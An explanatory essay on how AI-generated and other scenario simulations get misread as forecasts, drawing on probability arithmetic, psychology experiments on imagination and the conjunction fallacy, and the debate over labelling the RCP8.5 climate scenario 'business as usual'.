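# When AI Scenario Simulations Are Read as Forecasts

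## What a scenario says and what a forecast says

A scenario describes a course of events that follows from stated assumptions. Its author doesn't claim that the assumptions will hold. A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, ideally with a probability. Climate scientists, central bankers, epidemiologists and military planners produce both, and many of them firmly distinguish between them. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The foreword to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures written for policymakers, gives much the same warning.

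Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London told a workshop on epidemic modelling that people often lump projections, scenarios and reasonable worst cases together as "forecasts", according to the workshop's report, *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. A planner who reads a scenario as a forecast may spend heavily on an unlikely event, or stop trusting the modellers when it doesn't happen. The problem now extends well beyond specialist modelling groups, because anyone with a language model can produce a plausible scenario in seconds.

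*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* distinguishes forecasting models, which try to predict "what will happen", from scenario models, which try to work out "what would happen if" certain circumstances came about. The paper rightly treats the boundary as blurred, since every forecast also rests on assumptions. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) base the distinction on how the modeller handles uncertainty. A forecaster who is unsure how many people will accept a vaccine includes that uncertainty in the forecast, which widens its range. A scenario author fixes uptake at, say, 40% as the scenario's condition and works out the consequences. Scenario authors often give probabilities for the outcomes if the condition holds, but they usually give none for the condition itself.

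Economists use the term "conditional forecast" for a claim that falls between a scenario and an unconditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) defines it as a projection of some variables given the future paths of others, such as inflation if the oil price follows a particular course. An unconditional forecast takes no future path as known. Most headline forecasts from central banks are conditional in this sense, and Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, calls all such forecasts "what-if" exercises in the speech *Central reservations*. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) also treats a central bank's baseline (the scenario against which it compares the others) as a conditional statement. A publication labelled a forecast may therefore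 be making either a conditional or an unconditional claim.

Conditional statements are useful because a forecast alone gives little help with a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, points out that a decision maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. It calls on forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different levels of investment.

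### Three kinds of AI output

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the philosopher Stephan Hartmann's definition of a simulation as the imitation of one process by another. A computer simulation does this with a program, and a run is one execution of that program from start to finish. If the program involves chance, a thousand runs can all turn out differently.

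The simplest scenario an AI system can produce is a written account of a possible future. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a language model writes a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, about some harm that generative AI has done to the news. The researchers then have it rewrite the story as if Congress had passed particular measures, such as requiring publishers to provide tools that identify AI-written articles. They instruct the model to leave out analysis, so the story gives no numerical estimates and no reminder that the law is an assumption.

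A simulated population instead produces percentages that look much like survey results. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) built 3,200 personas from the records of a Canadian survey of adult skills and had a language model answer as each one, rating 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. Of the support ratings, 99.5% fell in the upper half of the scale, compared with 35.9% of the effectiveness ratings. Das and colleagues say outright that these are not estimates of Canadian public opinion, but a newspaper could still report the first figure as "99.5% support".

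Language models can also play wargames, which are exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models act as leaders of rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Payne supplied the crises, the two countries, a menu of 30 actions running from surrender to thermonuclear launch, and a small chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more escalatory one. The results of such a game are conditional on everything the designer wrote. Applying them to real governments also requires assuming that the models choose as human leaders would, and Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only after calibration against human reasoning.

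### From a conditional probability to an overall one

In a hypothetical case, a port city asks for a simulation of a three-month closure of its port. In 80% of the runs, local prices rise by more than 5%. A city councillor reads the summary and concludes that there is an 80% chance of a sharp price rise.

The 80% is at best a conditional probability: how likely the outcome is if the condition holds. The councillor wants the overall probability, which also counts the chance of the condition itself:

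overall probability = P(outcome if condition) × P(condition) + P(outcome if not) × P(not condition)

Suppose the closure has a 10% chance of happening, and suppose prices would have a 5% chance of rising that much without it. Then

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125

The overall probability of the price rise is 12.5%. The councillor's 80% would be right only if the closure were certain, and even a 50% chance of the price rise would require a 60% chance of closure. The simulation is still useful, though. The closure accounts for 8 of the 12.5 percentage points, so a city concerned about prices should probably consider the risks to its port.

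The formula also helps show where to focus effort. If the simulation overstates the risk and the true conditional probability is 50%, the overall figure drops from 12.5% to 9.5%. If instead the chance of closure is 20%, not the 10% the city assumed, the overall figure rises to 20%. In this example, a modest error in the chance of closure changes the overall figure more than a large error in the model does, yet the simulation doesn't help estimate that chance.

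"Not condition" covers everything other than the scenario, including a closure of six weeks, so the 5% has to allow for milder versions of the same disruption. A condition also usually includes more than its name suggests. The port simulation would have to fix the price of fuel, the spare capacity of neighbouring ports and the government's response, and P(condition) is the chance that all of these occur together with the closure. The Government Office for Science built its AI scenarios on the assumption that the UK government does not intervene at all. Their main readers are the officials who would intervene, and who are therefore most likely to make the condition false.

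With more than two possibilities, each scenario gets a scenario weight, meaning its probability, and the overall probability is the sum of each weight times its conditional probability. Runge and colleagues hold that a weighted set of scenarios can become a proper forecast if the set spans the full range of uncertainty and someone specifies how likely each scenario is. Few sets meet both conditions. When Runge and colleagues reviewed 17 rounds of projections by the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, they classed 3 as comparisons of decisions, 6 as tests of whether the best decision depended on some unknown, 8 as explorations of uncertainty for other purposes, and none as designed for forecasting. The five AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science could not be weighted and summed this way as they stand either, because they are not mutually exclusive. The real future could have elements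 of several, or pass from one to another.

### Four misreadings

The councillor forgot the condition. A well-documented real case comes from monetary policy. In February 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it would not raise its interest rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent, and that it did not expect this before 2024 at the earliest. The statement combined a rule with a forecast of when its condition would be met. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* found that the date "came to dominate the interpretation". The bank conceded that many people heard a promise, in a passage that InvestorDaily quoted in *RBA to limit forward guidance on interest rates*. The bank raised the rate in 2022 and drew extensive criticism. Careless reading was only part of the problem. The bank was also holding down the yield on government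 bonds that matured in April 2024, which gave the public a second reason to focus on that year, and its review accepts that it could have stressed the condition more.

Another mistake is to take the worst case as the baseline. Baguelin's example of a reasonable worst case is an epidemic in which people comply poorly with restrictions and few accept the vaccine, though not implausibly few. Hospital managers may be right to prepare for that. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. The managers go wrong if they start to expect the epidemic they have prepared for, and ambiguous terms make this easier to do. The Government Office for Science hopes its five scenarios will serve as a "shared baseline" across government, meaning a common starting point for planning. An official who remembers only the most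 extreme of the five, in which AI outperforms human experts at nearly everything and unsafe systems pose severe risks, could think the government expects it to happen.

People also assume that the middle scenario is the most likely. Taylor credits his predecessor Charles Goodhart with warning that an odd number of scenarios encourages this assumption. In April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios, A, B and C, and no central forecast. Based on the options market, Bank staff had set C at roughly the 95th percentile of energy-price outcomes. Taylor later plotted the path that the Bank's usual assumptions would have produced, and it ran between A and B. A reader who took B for the Bank's best guess would therefore have been somewhat wrong, and nothing in the publication would have corrected the mistake. Readers who make the same assumption about the five AI scenarios would choose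 the third, which features an economic boom. But it comes third because of the level of AI capability it assumes, and the Government Office for Science put any estimate of likelihood outside the scope of the exercise.

The last misreading is to take the share of runs with a given outcome as the real-world probability of that outcome. Readers can make this mistake even when they remember the condition. "Prices rise in 80% of runs" describes a program and its settings, and 80% is the chance of a price rise in a real closure only if the program is accurate. Payne's games show how much the settings matter. Claude Sonnet 4 won 67% of its games against the other two models, but it won all of those without a deadline and 33% of those with one, so the overall figure depends on the mix of games Payne scheduled. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which presents a system for simulating whole societies with language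 models, states that a difference between two simulated branches holds under the model's assumptions, and that a claim about real causes needs outside evidence.

The share of simulated people who change their behaviour can depend heavily on the method used to predict it. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026), whose company sells the platform used, simulated the planned closure of a section of metro. The same 1,425 simulated riders faced the same delays each time, and only the method of predicting their response changed. The share predicted to change their behaviour was 9.3% using a conventional rule of thumb for how travel falls as journeys lengthen, 11.8% using a language model that started from that rule, and 45% using the language model without a starting rule. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody can say which figure is closest. Imam has registered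 the 11.8% prediction in advance so that it can be scored later, which most such exercises don't do.

### When a scenario should change a forecast

A scenario can change a careful reader's beliefs, and is often meant to. Runge and colleagues describe horizon scanning, the construction of plausible extremes, as a way to make people aware of possibilities they had missed, and the Government Office for Science says that scenarios "expose blind spots".

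Go back to the port. Suppose a reader had thought that trucks would replace the ships, and so had put the chance of a sharp price rise during a closure at only 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, her overall probability was 6.5%. The simulation draws her attention to a mechanism she had overlooked: the region's only large cold store is inside the port, so trucked food would have nowhere to go. She checks, finds that this is true, and moves her 20% to 80%. Her overall probability nearly doubles, to 12.5%, and she has made no mistake. (The checking matters. A mechanism inside a simulation is a hypothesis until somebody confirms that the world works that way.)

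She might also learn something from the choice to simulate a closure. If the port's insurer commissioned the work and knows how the wage talks with the dockers are going, its choice is some evidence that a closure has become more likely. The strength of that evidence depends on how the author chooses scenarios. Adrian and colleagues report that staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, pick alternative scenarios for their policymakers by which risks seem most salient, typically with no formal criterion. The December 2007 set included a credit crunch, which a reader could reasonably have taken as a sign that the staff were worried about one. The Federal Reserve's stress tests, by contrast, which calculate how banks would fare in a hypothetical downturn, follow a rule for severity. *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* states that its scenarios are not forecasts. It also explains that the imagined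 recession will generally be more severe when the real economy is expanding, so a harsher test is not a sign of trouble ahead.

A reader is justified in changing her belief when she can identify which term in the formula changed and what evidence changed it. The port reader can do this for the cold store, and perhaps for the insurer. Ten pages about idle cranes and empty shelves may make the closure feel more likely, but they contain no evidence that the port will close, because the simulation took the closure as given.

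## Why describing a future makes it seem more likely

People who picture an event tend to think it more likely afterward. Psychologists have studied this effect since at least the 1970s, mostly with students and mostly using elections, sports results or invented sales figures. Their participants did not read AI simulations, but the mechanisms look general enough to apply to people who do. The size of the effects could well differ.

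### Imagining an outcome

The simplest experiments are in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, a Carter victory seemed more likely to those who had imagined it than to those who had imagined a Ford victory.

In the other experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, they were University of Pittsburgh students and the team was their own. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game. But imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record.

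Carroll also asked some participants to explain the outcome they imagined, but this made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it more believable by supplying causes. Carroll concluded that imagining an event could be enough, because people judge how likely it is partly by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic).

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Hirt and Markman also describe the effect as consistent across studies. Koehler explains the effect differently, and proposes that people do the task by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and checking how well it fits what they know. While they hold the assumption, it changes how they picture the problem,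 weigh evidence and look for more information, in ways that put the alternatives at a disadvantage. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

Reading a scenario is that sort of task. To follow the port simulation, the councillor has to suppose that the port has closed and work through the consequences. If Koehler is right, the councillor will finish it thinking the closure is more likely than she did before.

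Such beliefs can persist even after people learn that the evidence for them was made up. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe an experiment that Anderson published in 1982. Participants studied data on firefighters' willingness to take risks and their job performance, and some wrote an explanation of why risk-takers would do better, or why they would do worse. Anderson then told them that the data were fictional. Those who had written one explanation still tended to see a stronger relationship than those who had written none. Also explaining the opposite relationship reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. Having people describe both possible relationships before they saw any data worked equally well.

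### Adding detail and causes

Suppose a story about the port has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. A sixth step with the same chance would lower it to about 26%. Further detail can never make a story more probable, but it can make the story more convincing, because each step helps explain the next.

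The standard demonstration comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia a sketch of a woman called Linda, whose personality resembled that of an active feminist much more than that of a bank teller. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

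Expertise did not reliably prevent the error. When people ranked a longer list of statements about Linda, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it. Practising physicians made the same kind of error in an average of 91% of cases on a medical version of the problem. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better when they rated the statements about Linda on a scale, but 36% of them still made the error.

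Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, questioning 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the combination is necessarily less likely. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.) In a similar question, estimates averaged 0.22% for a 30% drop in US oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. Nobody saw both versions of a question, so nobody could notice the contradiction, and readers of a scenario report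 usually see only one version too.

Descriptions seem to be especially persuasive when one detail helps cause another. In another problem, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man picked from a health survey had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the link by asking about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the figure fell to 29%.

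Their explanation describes something close to the councillor's mistake. People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together, and the higher conditional figure pulls the other estimate up. They tested this by asking 147 students what percentage of the men in the survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the combined group the higher figure, putting it at 45% on average. A separate set of students, asked for the percentage of heart attacks among the men over 55, averaged 59%. The students who made the error averaged less than that, so they had not simply answered the conditional question by mistake. Their estimates seem to have moved only part of the way towards the conditional probability.

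Some of the gap between the groups in the Istanbul study may be reasonable. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland could learn from the question that a diplomatic break had a plausible cause, and raise her estimate for a good reason, as the port reader did when she found out about the cold store. This doesn't explain the Linda result, because those students had both statements in front of them.

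The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, which Collins discusses in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argued that errors like this one can disappear when the question asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that the error rate dropped from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 surveyed men fell into each group, and to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. So the wording matters a great deal, at least when there is a real group to count. A one-off event such as a war has no obvious group of cases, so a builder who writes "in 100 futures like this one" has to explain where those futures came from.

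Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce the error, and they warn that the results don't measure how common it is. When they removed the sketch of Linda's personality, almost everyone answered correctly. But scenario authors have good reason to include similar detail. Someone who asks a language model for a realistic account of a future will get motives, causes and consequences that fit together, and these are the additions that raised people's estimates in the experiments.

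### Dividing one future into several

A port manager might put the chance of a three-month closure at 10%. Asked separately about a closure caused by a strike, a storm, a cyberattack or a ship sunk in the channel, she might say 6%, 5%, 5% and 3%. If no two of these could happen together, her answers imply a 19% chance of closure, before counting any other cause.

Those figures are invented, but Tversky and Kahneman give good reason to expect similar ones. They had three groups rate the probability of statements about Linda on a nine-point scale. "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3. A version adding that she might or might not be an active feminist averaged 3.9, although it describes the same event. Mentioning one way the statement could be true was enough to raise its rating. A definite statement that she was both a bank teller and an active feminist averaged 4.5.

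The same thing happened with a forecast. Students estimated a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Other students estimated a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The second estimate was higher, although it covered only one of the possible causes included in the first. Adding separate estimates for hurricanes and failed dams would have pushed the total even further above 2.2%.

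This affects anyone who assigns scenario weights one at a time. If the scenarios exclude each other and cover every possibility, the weights must sum to 100%. A builder who gets 140% can scale them all down, but can't tell from the total which weight was inflated. Readers who don't add up the weights won't notice the problem.

Describing some futures can also make the ones left undescribed seem less likely. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios favour an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely, such as a plan that fails. Nobody writes a scenario for each small thing that could go wrong. In a set of five scenarios, the chance that none of them happens is probably the most important one to state as a number.

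### Turning a range into a single outcome

People can also miss that a statement concerns uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the "deterministic construal error". They showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket around the expected value, marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. Several redesigns, including dashed lines and blurred ends, barely changed the error rate. When people received the same information only as text, 94% identified the right numbers.

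Professionals make this mistake too. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which a third of weather forecasters took deeper colour on a map to mean more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain. Words and numbers can also be misread. Most respondents in a German survey took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

Joslyn and Savelli think people substitute an easier reading for a harder one without noticing, because one outcome is easier to keep in mind than several outcomes with a likelihood for each. They expect this in any field, though their evidence comes from weather and climate. A reader of the port simulation could take "prices rise in 80% of runs" to mean that 80% of prices rise.

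People still understand that forecasts can miss. Participants who saw only a single temperature expected a wider spread of possible temperatures than those who saw the 80% range. The errors began when participants misidentified what a display showed. Most experiments cannot detect this mistake because the researchers tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty, an explanation that someone reading a chart in a briefing pack doesn't get.

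### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Scenario planners argue that people are usually too sure of one future and that working through several makes them less sure, which seems to contradict much of the above. Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s, and its response to the 1973 oil crisis made the method popular with other companies. Anderson's firefighter experiment gives the planners' argument some support, since explaining the opposite relationship weakened people's attachment to the one they had explained first.

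The best-known evidence in favour is an experiment that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993. MBA students chose strategic issues, forecast related quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer.

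An experiment with a control group suggested the opposite. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised their confidence in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. Kuhn and Sniezek treated subjective uncertainty as separate from confidence, and it did vary with the number and type of scenarios. The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because Schoemaker's wider ranges look more like a measure of uncertainty than of confidence, and a person can give a wider range and still feel surer of it.

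Business forecasters usually also have a record of past figures. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave participants past data and a model's forecast. Some also received a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or both. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that the scenarios made people more confident when they expressed their forecasts as ranges. In an earlier sales-forecasting experiment, Schnaars and Topol (1987) found that scenarios raised confidence without improving accuracy.

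Goodwin and colleagues then found that scenarios could make forecasts less accurate. They gave 68 business students at Bilkent University 20 weeks of demand figures for each of six phones and tablets. The figures were artificial and varied randomly around a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast for the following week. Students who saw only the figures missed it by 16.9 units on average. Those who also received a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario missed by 24.3, and those with a strongly worded pair missed by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program missed by 10.7.

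The students seem to have picked whichever scenario agreed with the latest week's figure and discounted the other. If demand had just risen by chance, they used the optimistic scenario to explain the rise and forecast that it would last. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Across all the groups, 402 of 408 answers implied less variation in demand than there was.

Presenting an opposite scenario may not balance the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that when people based a forecast on one scenario and had also seen its opposite, their forecasts became more extreme in the direction of the scenario they were using, and they became more confident. Anderson's participants, by contrast, had to write the opposing explanation themselves, and Schoemaker's students worked on problems they had chosen. Perhaps reading an alternative is not enough, and people need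 to build one themselves before they rely less on the original, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the point. Writing explanations can also have a drawback. Litchfield and Fan found that in a case about employee theft, having several good explanations could leave people feeling that they needed no more data, even when they had written the explanations themselves.

These participants were, or probably were, all students. Phadnis and colleagues instead studied executives, government planners and other specialists whose advice US transport agencies intended to use. Before seeing any scenario, the experts said whether an agency should make particular investments over the next 30 years, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Each group read about its scenario, watched a video of it, discussed it and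 voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. Later that day, everyone saw all the scenarios.

At a workshop for an ocean port, average confidence was 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 1 means certain, although about 70% of individual judgments changed. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that considering several scenarios neither raises nor lowers experts' confidence overall, which differs from the results of both student experiments.

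After working with only their own scenario, the experts adjusted their advice about the real next 30 years to fit it. They did so even though the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, which meant an expert's scenario was no guide to which future was coming. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the judgments that changed became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had voted an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed fewer of their judgments, about 36%.

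This is suggestive evidence that professionals treat an assigned scenario partly as a forecast. However, Phadnis and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely they thought their scenario was, and the study had no control group. The experts whose judgments were changing also cast the votes that labelled an investment useful, so an expert who came to favor a rail line for an unrelated reason would have affected both the votes and the measured change in judgment.

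The case for scenarios is stronger when they are judged by the quality of people's choices. In a third workshop, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of choices that went to the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts by asking participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented one or the other. Participants who saw scenarios chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty significantly more often than those who saw forecasts. This seems to be largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst cases. But in Carroll's experiments, dwelling on an outcome also made it seem more likely, so using scenarios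 could improve a planner's strategy while making their estimates of probability less accurate.

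## Naming a scenario: "business as usual" and "AI 2027"

Most people who hear of a scenario never read it. They see its name in a chart legend, a headline or another paper's abstract, and if the name is "business as usual", they will reasonably assume that somebody expects it to happen. Climate scientists have argued for years about the emissions scenario RCP8.5, which came to be called "business as usual" although its developers had not assigned it a likelihood.

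### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

Nobody can predict how much coal people will burn in 2080, so climate modellers run their models on assumed emissions. In 2011 researchers published four sets of assumptions, called representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. Each is numbered by its radiative forcing in 2100, a measure of how much extra heat the climate system traps, in watts per square metre. In its 2013 report, the IPCC estimated that the highest pathway, RCP8.5, would bring about 4.3C of warming by the last two decades of this century, according to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026).

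Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explains that RCP8.5's developers wanted one very high case and chose one around the 90th percentile of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. That percentile only ranks RCP8.5 among the scenarios researchers had happened to write, which are not a random sample of possible futures, so it does not imply a 10% chance of emissions at least as high. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used a probabilistic set of emissions paths. In that set, the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is well below 1%.

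The label came from the paper that introduced the scenario, in which Keywan Riahi and colleagues described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was one of the high-emission scenarios among the many without climate policy. But readers could also take it to mean that business as usual leads to high emissions, and that interpretation spread. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

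Using the phrase in the second sense confuses a condition, that governments adopt no climate policy, with one of its outcomes. RCP8.5 also requires rapid population growth, slow technological progress and a several-fold increase in coal use, which would be unusual. Detlef van Vuuren, one of the scientists behind the RCPs, told Hausfather that somewhat lower emissions could come about in many more ways. In one survey, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among the possible no-policy outcomes. That probability is conditional, so if the chance of no climate policy were 50%, and emissions this high were impossible with one, the overall probability would be 2.5%. Experts disagreed widely, though, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%.

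RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, so researchers who wanted a future without any had no other RCP to choose. The designers had warned against using it this way. The four pathways came from four different models, with different assumptions about population and technology, so the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 doesn't measure what climate policy achieves. Their matching names make them look like one model run with four different settings. The names are also codes that mean nothing to outsiders, and some people take the 8.5 for degrees of warming. Researchers who used the code probably felt they had to explain it, and "business as usual" was short and already in print.

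The IPCC had tried to drop the phrase "business as usual" a decade earlier. Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, fierce critics of RCP8.5, tell this history in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021). The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had a business-as-usual scenario. The team behind the 2000 scenarios highlighted four of them, so that no user could pick out a middle one as the most likely, and declared that a single "best guess" or "business as usual" scenario was "neither desirable nor possible".

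Pielke and Ritchie found almost 7,200 papers on Google Scholar that used RCP8.5 and were published between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. Pielke (2026), *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, found that RCP8.5 made up more than half of all references to RCPs in the US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment and nearly 60% in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice.

These counts measure the scenario's popularity, not how many people took it for a forecast. Scientists had good reasons to use it. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, and Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, explains that too few models reached 3C or 4C of warming under milder scenarios for scientists to study those temperatures. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (2021), a set of replies to Pielke and Ritchie in Issues in Science and Technology, NASA scientists compare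 counting mentions of a scenario to judging an article's honesty by how often the word "integrity" appears. Hausfather gives a rougher but more relevant figure, reporting that hundreds of papers referred to RCP8.5 as business as usual.

Treating RCP8.5 as a forecast can distort estimates of what climate policy achieves. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a South Korean study, describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue, refers to "the prediction of BAU scenario RCP 8.5", and compares RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 to estimate the effect of policy. It gives 4.8C of warming for RCP8.5 and 2.8C for RCP4.5, a difference of 2C. If the study had used a no-policy scenario one degree cooler, the warming that policy appears to prevent would have been 1C, half as much.

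An assessment can give the impression that a scenario is business as usual without using the term. The NASA scientists say that neither the US assessment nor recent IPCC reports used it. But Hausfather notes that the US assessment prominently claimed that emissions were tracking RCP8.5, and Pielke says that it treated RCP8.5 as the reference case and RCP4.5 as what successful policy would achieve. A reader who sees the two scenarios presented this way will take RCP8.5 as what happens if nobody acts.

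### The argument over the label

In January 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, published a commentary in *Nature* titled *Emissions – the “business as usual” story is misleading*. They wrote that the world imagined in RCP8.5 "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year".

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the use of RCP8.5 later that year. Their institute, Woodwell Climate Research Center, summarised the argument in *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. The institute said that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the total in RCP8.5, and that the scenario was also the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. When Hausfather and Peters objected, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) answered in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic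 nor misleading".

The 1% match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Peters had already pointed out to Hausfather that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because they all start from the same base year. A recent change in trend can also be hard to see in a running total, which includes all the earlier years. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions growth flattened after the early 2010s, and that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5.

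But Schwalm and colleagues were mainly concerned with the risks up to 2050, and they thought focusing on a distant and unknowable 2100 could distort decisions. On their figures, a scenario could approximate the next thirty years fairly well and the thirty after that poorly. Anyone who labels a scenario "business as usual" therefore needs to state the period the label covers.

The University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes the IPCC's 2022 advice that researchers can learn about severe risks from scenarios like RCP8.5 but should not call them "business as usual."

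By then the phrase had also changed meaning. In a 2019 passage that Skeptical Science reproduces, Ritchie and Hausfather wrote that a world with 3C of warming was now "business as usual". They meant the world that existing trends and policies were leading to, whereas Riahi had meant a world with no climate policy. Schmidt remarks that "‘business’ is no longer ‘usual’" because people have now acted on climate.

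### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The dispute reached the White House in May 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* listed RCP8.5 among its examples of government agencies using science misleadingly. According to the order, the agencies had used it to study the effects of a "higher" warming scenario. "Higher" is a fair description of RCP8.5, and a better name than "business as usual". Even Pielke, who had called for the scenario's retirement for years, wrote in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?* (2025) that the order's account of it fell short of a gold standard, and maybe of a bronze one. The order also tells federal employees to be transparent about how likely their scenarios are, but climate scientists have long disagreed about whether they can judge that.

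In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which describes the design of the seven scenarios that will feed into the next IPCC report. They left out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, which they said "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They also raised the low end of the range, because the world had already emitted too much. The new highest scenario leads to about 3.3C of warming by 2100, according to McSweeney and colleagues.

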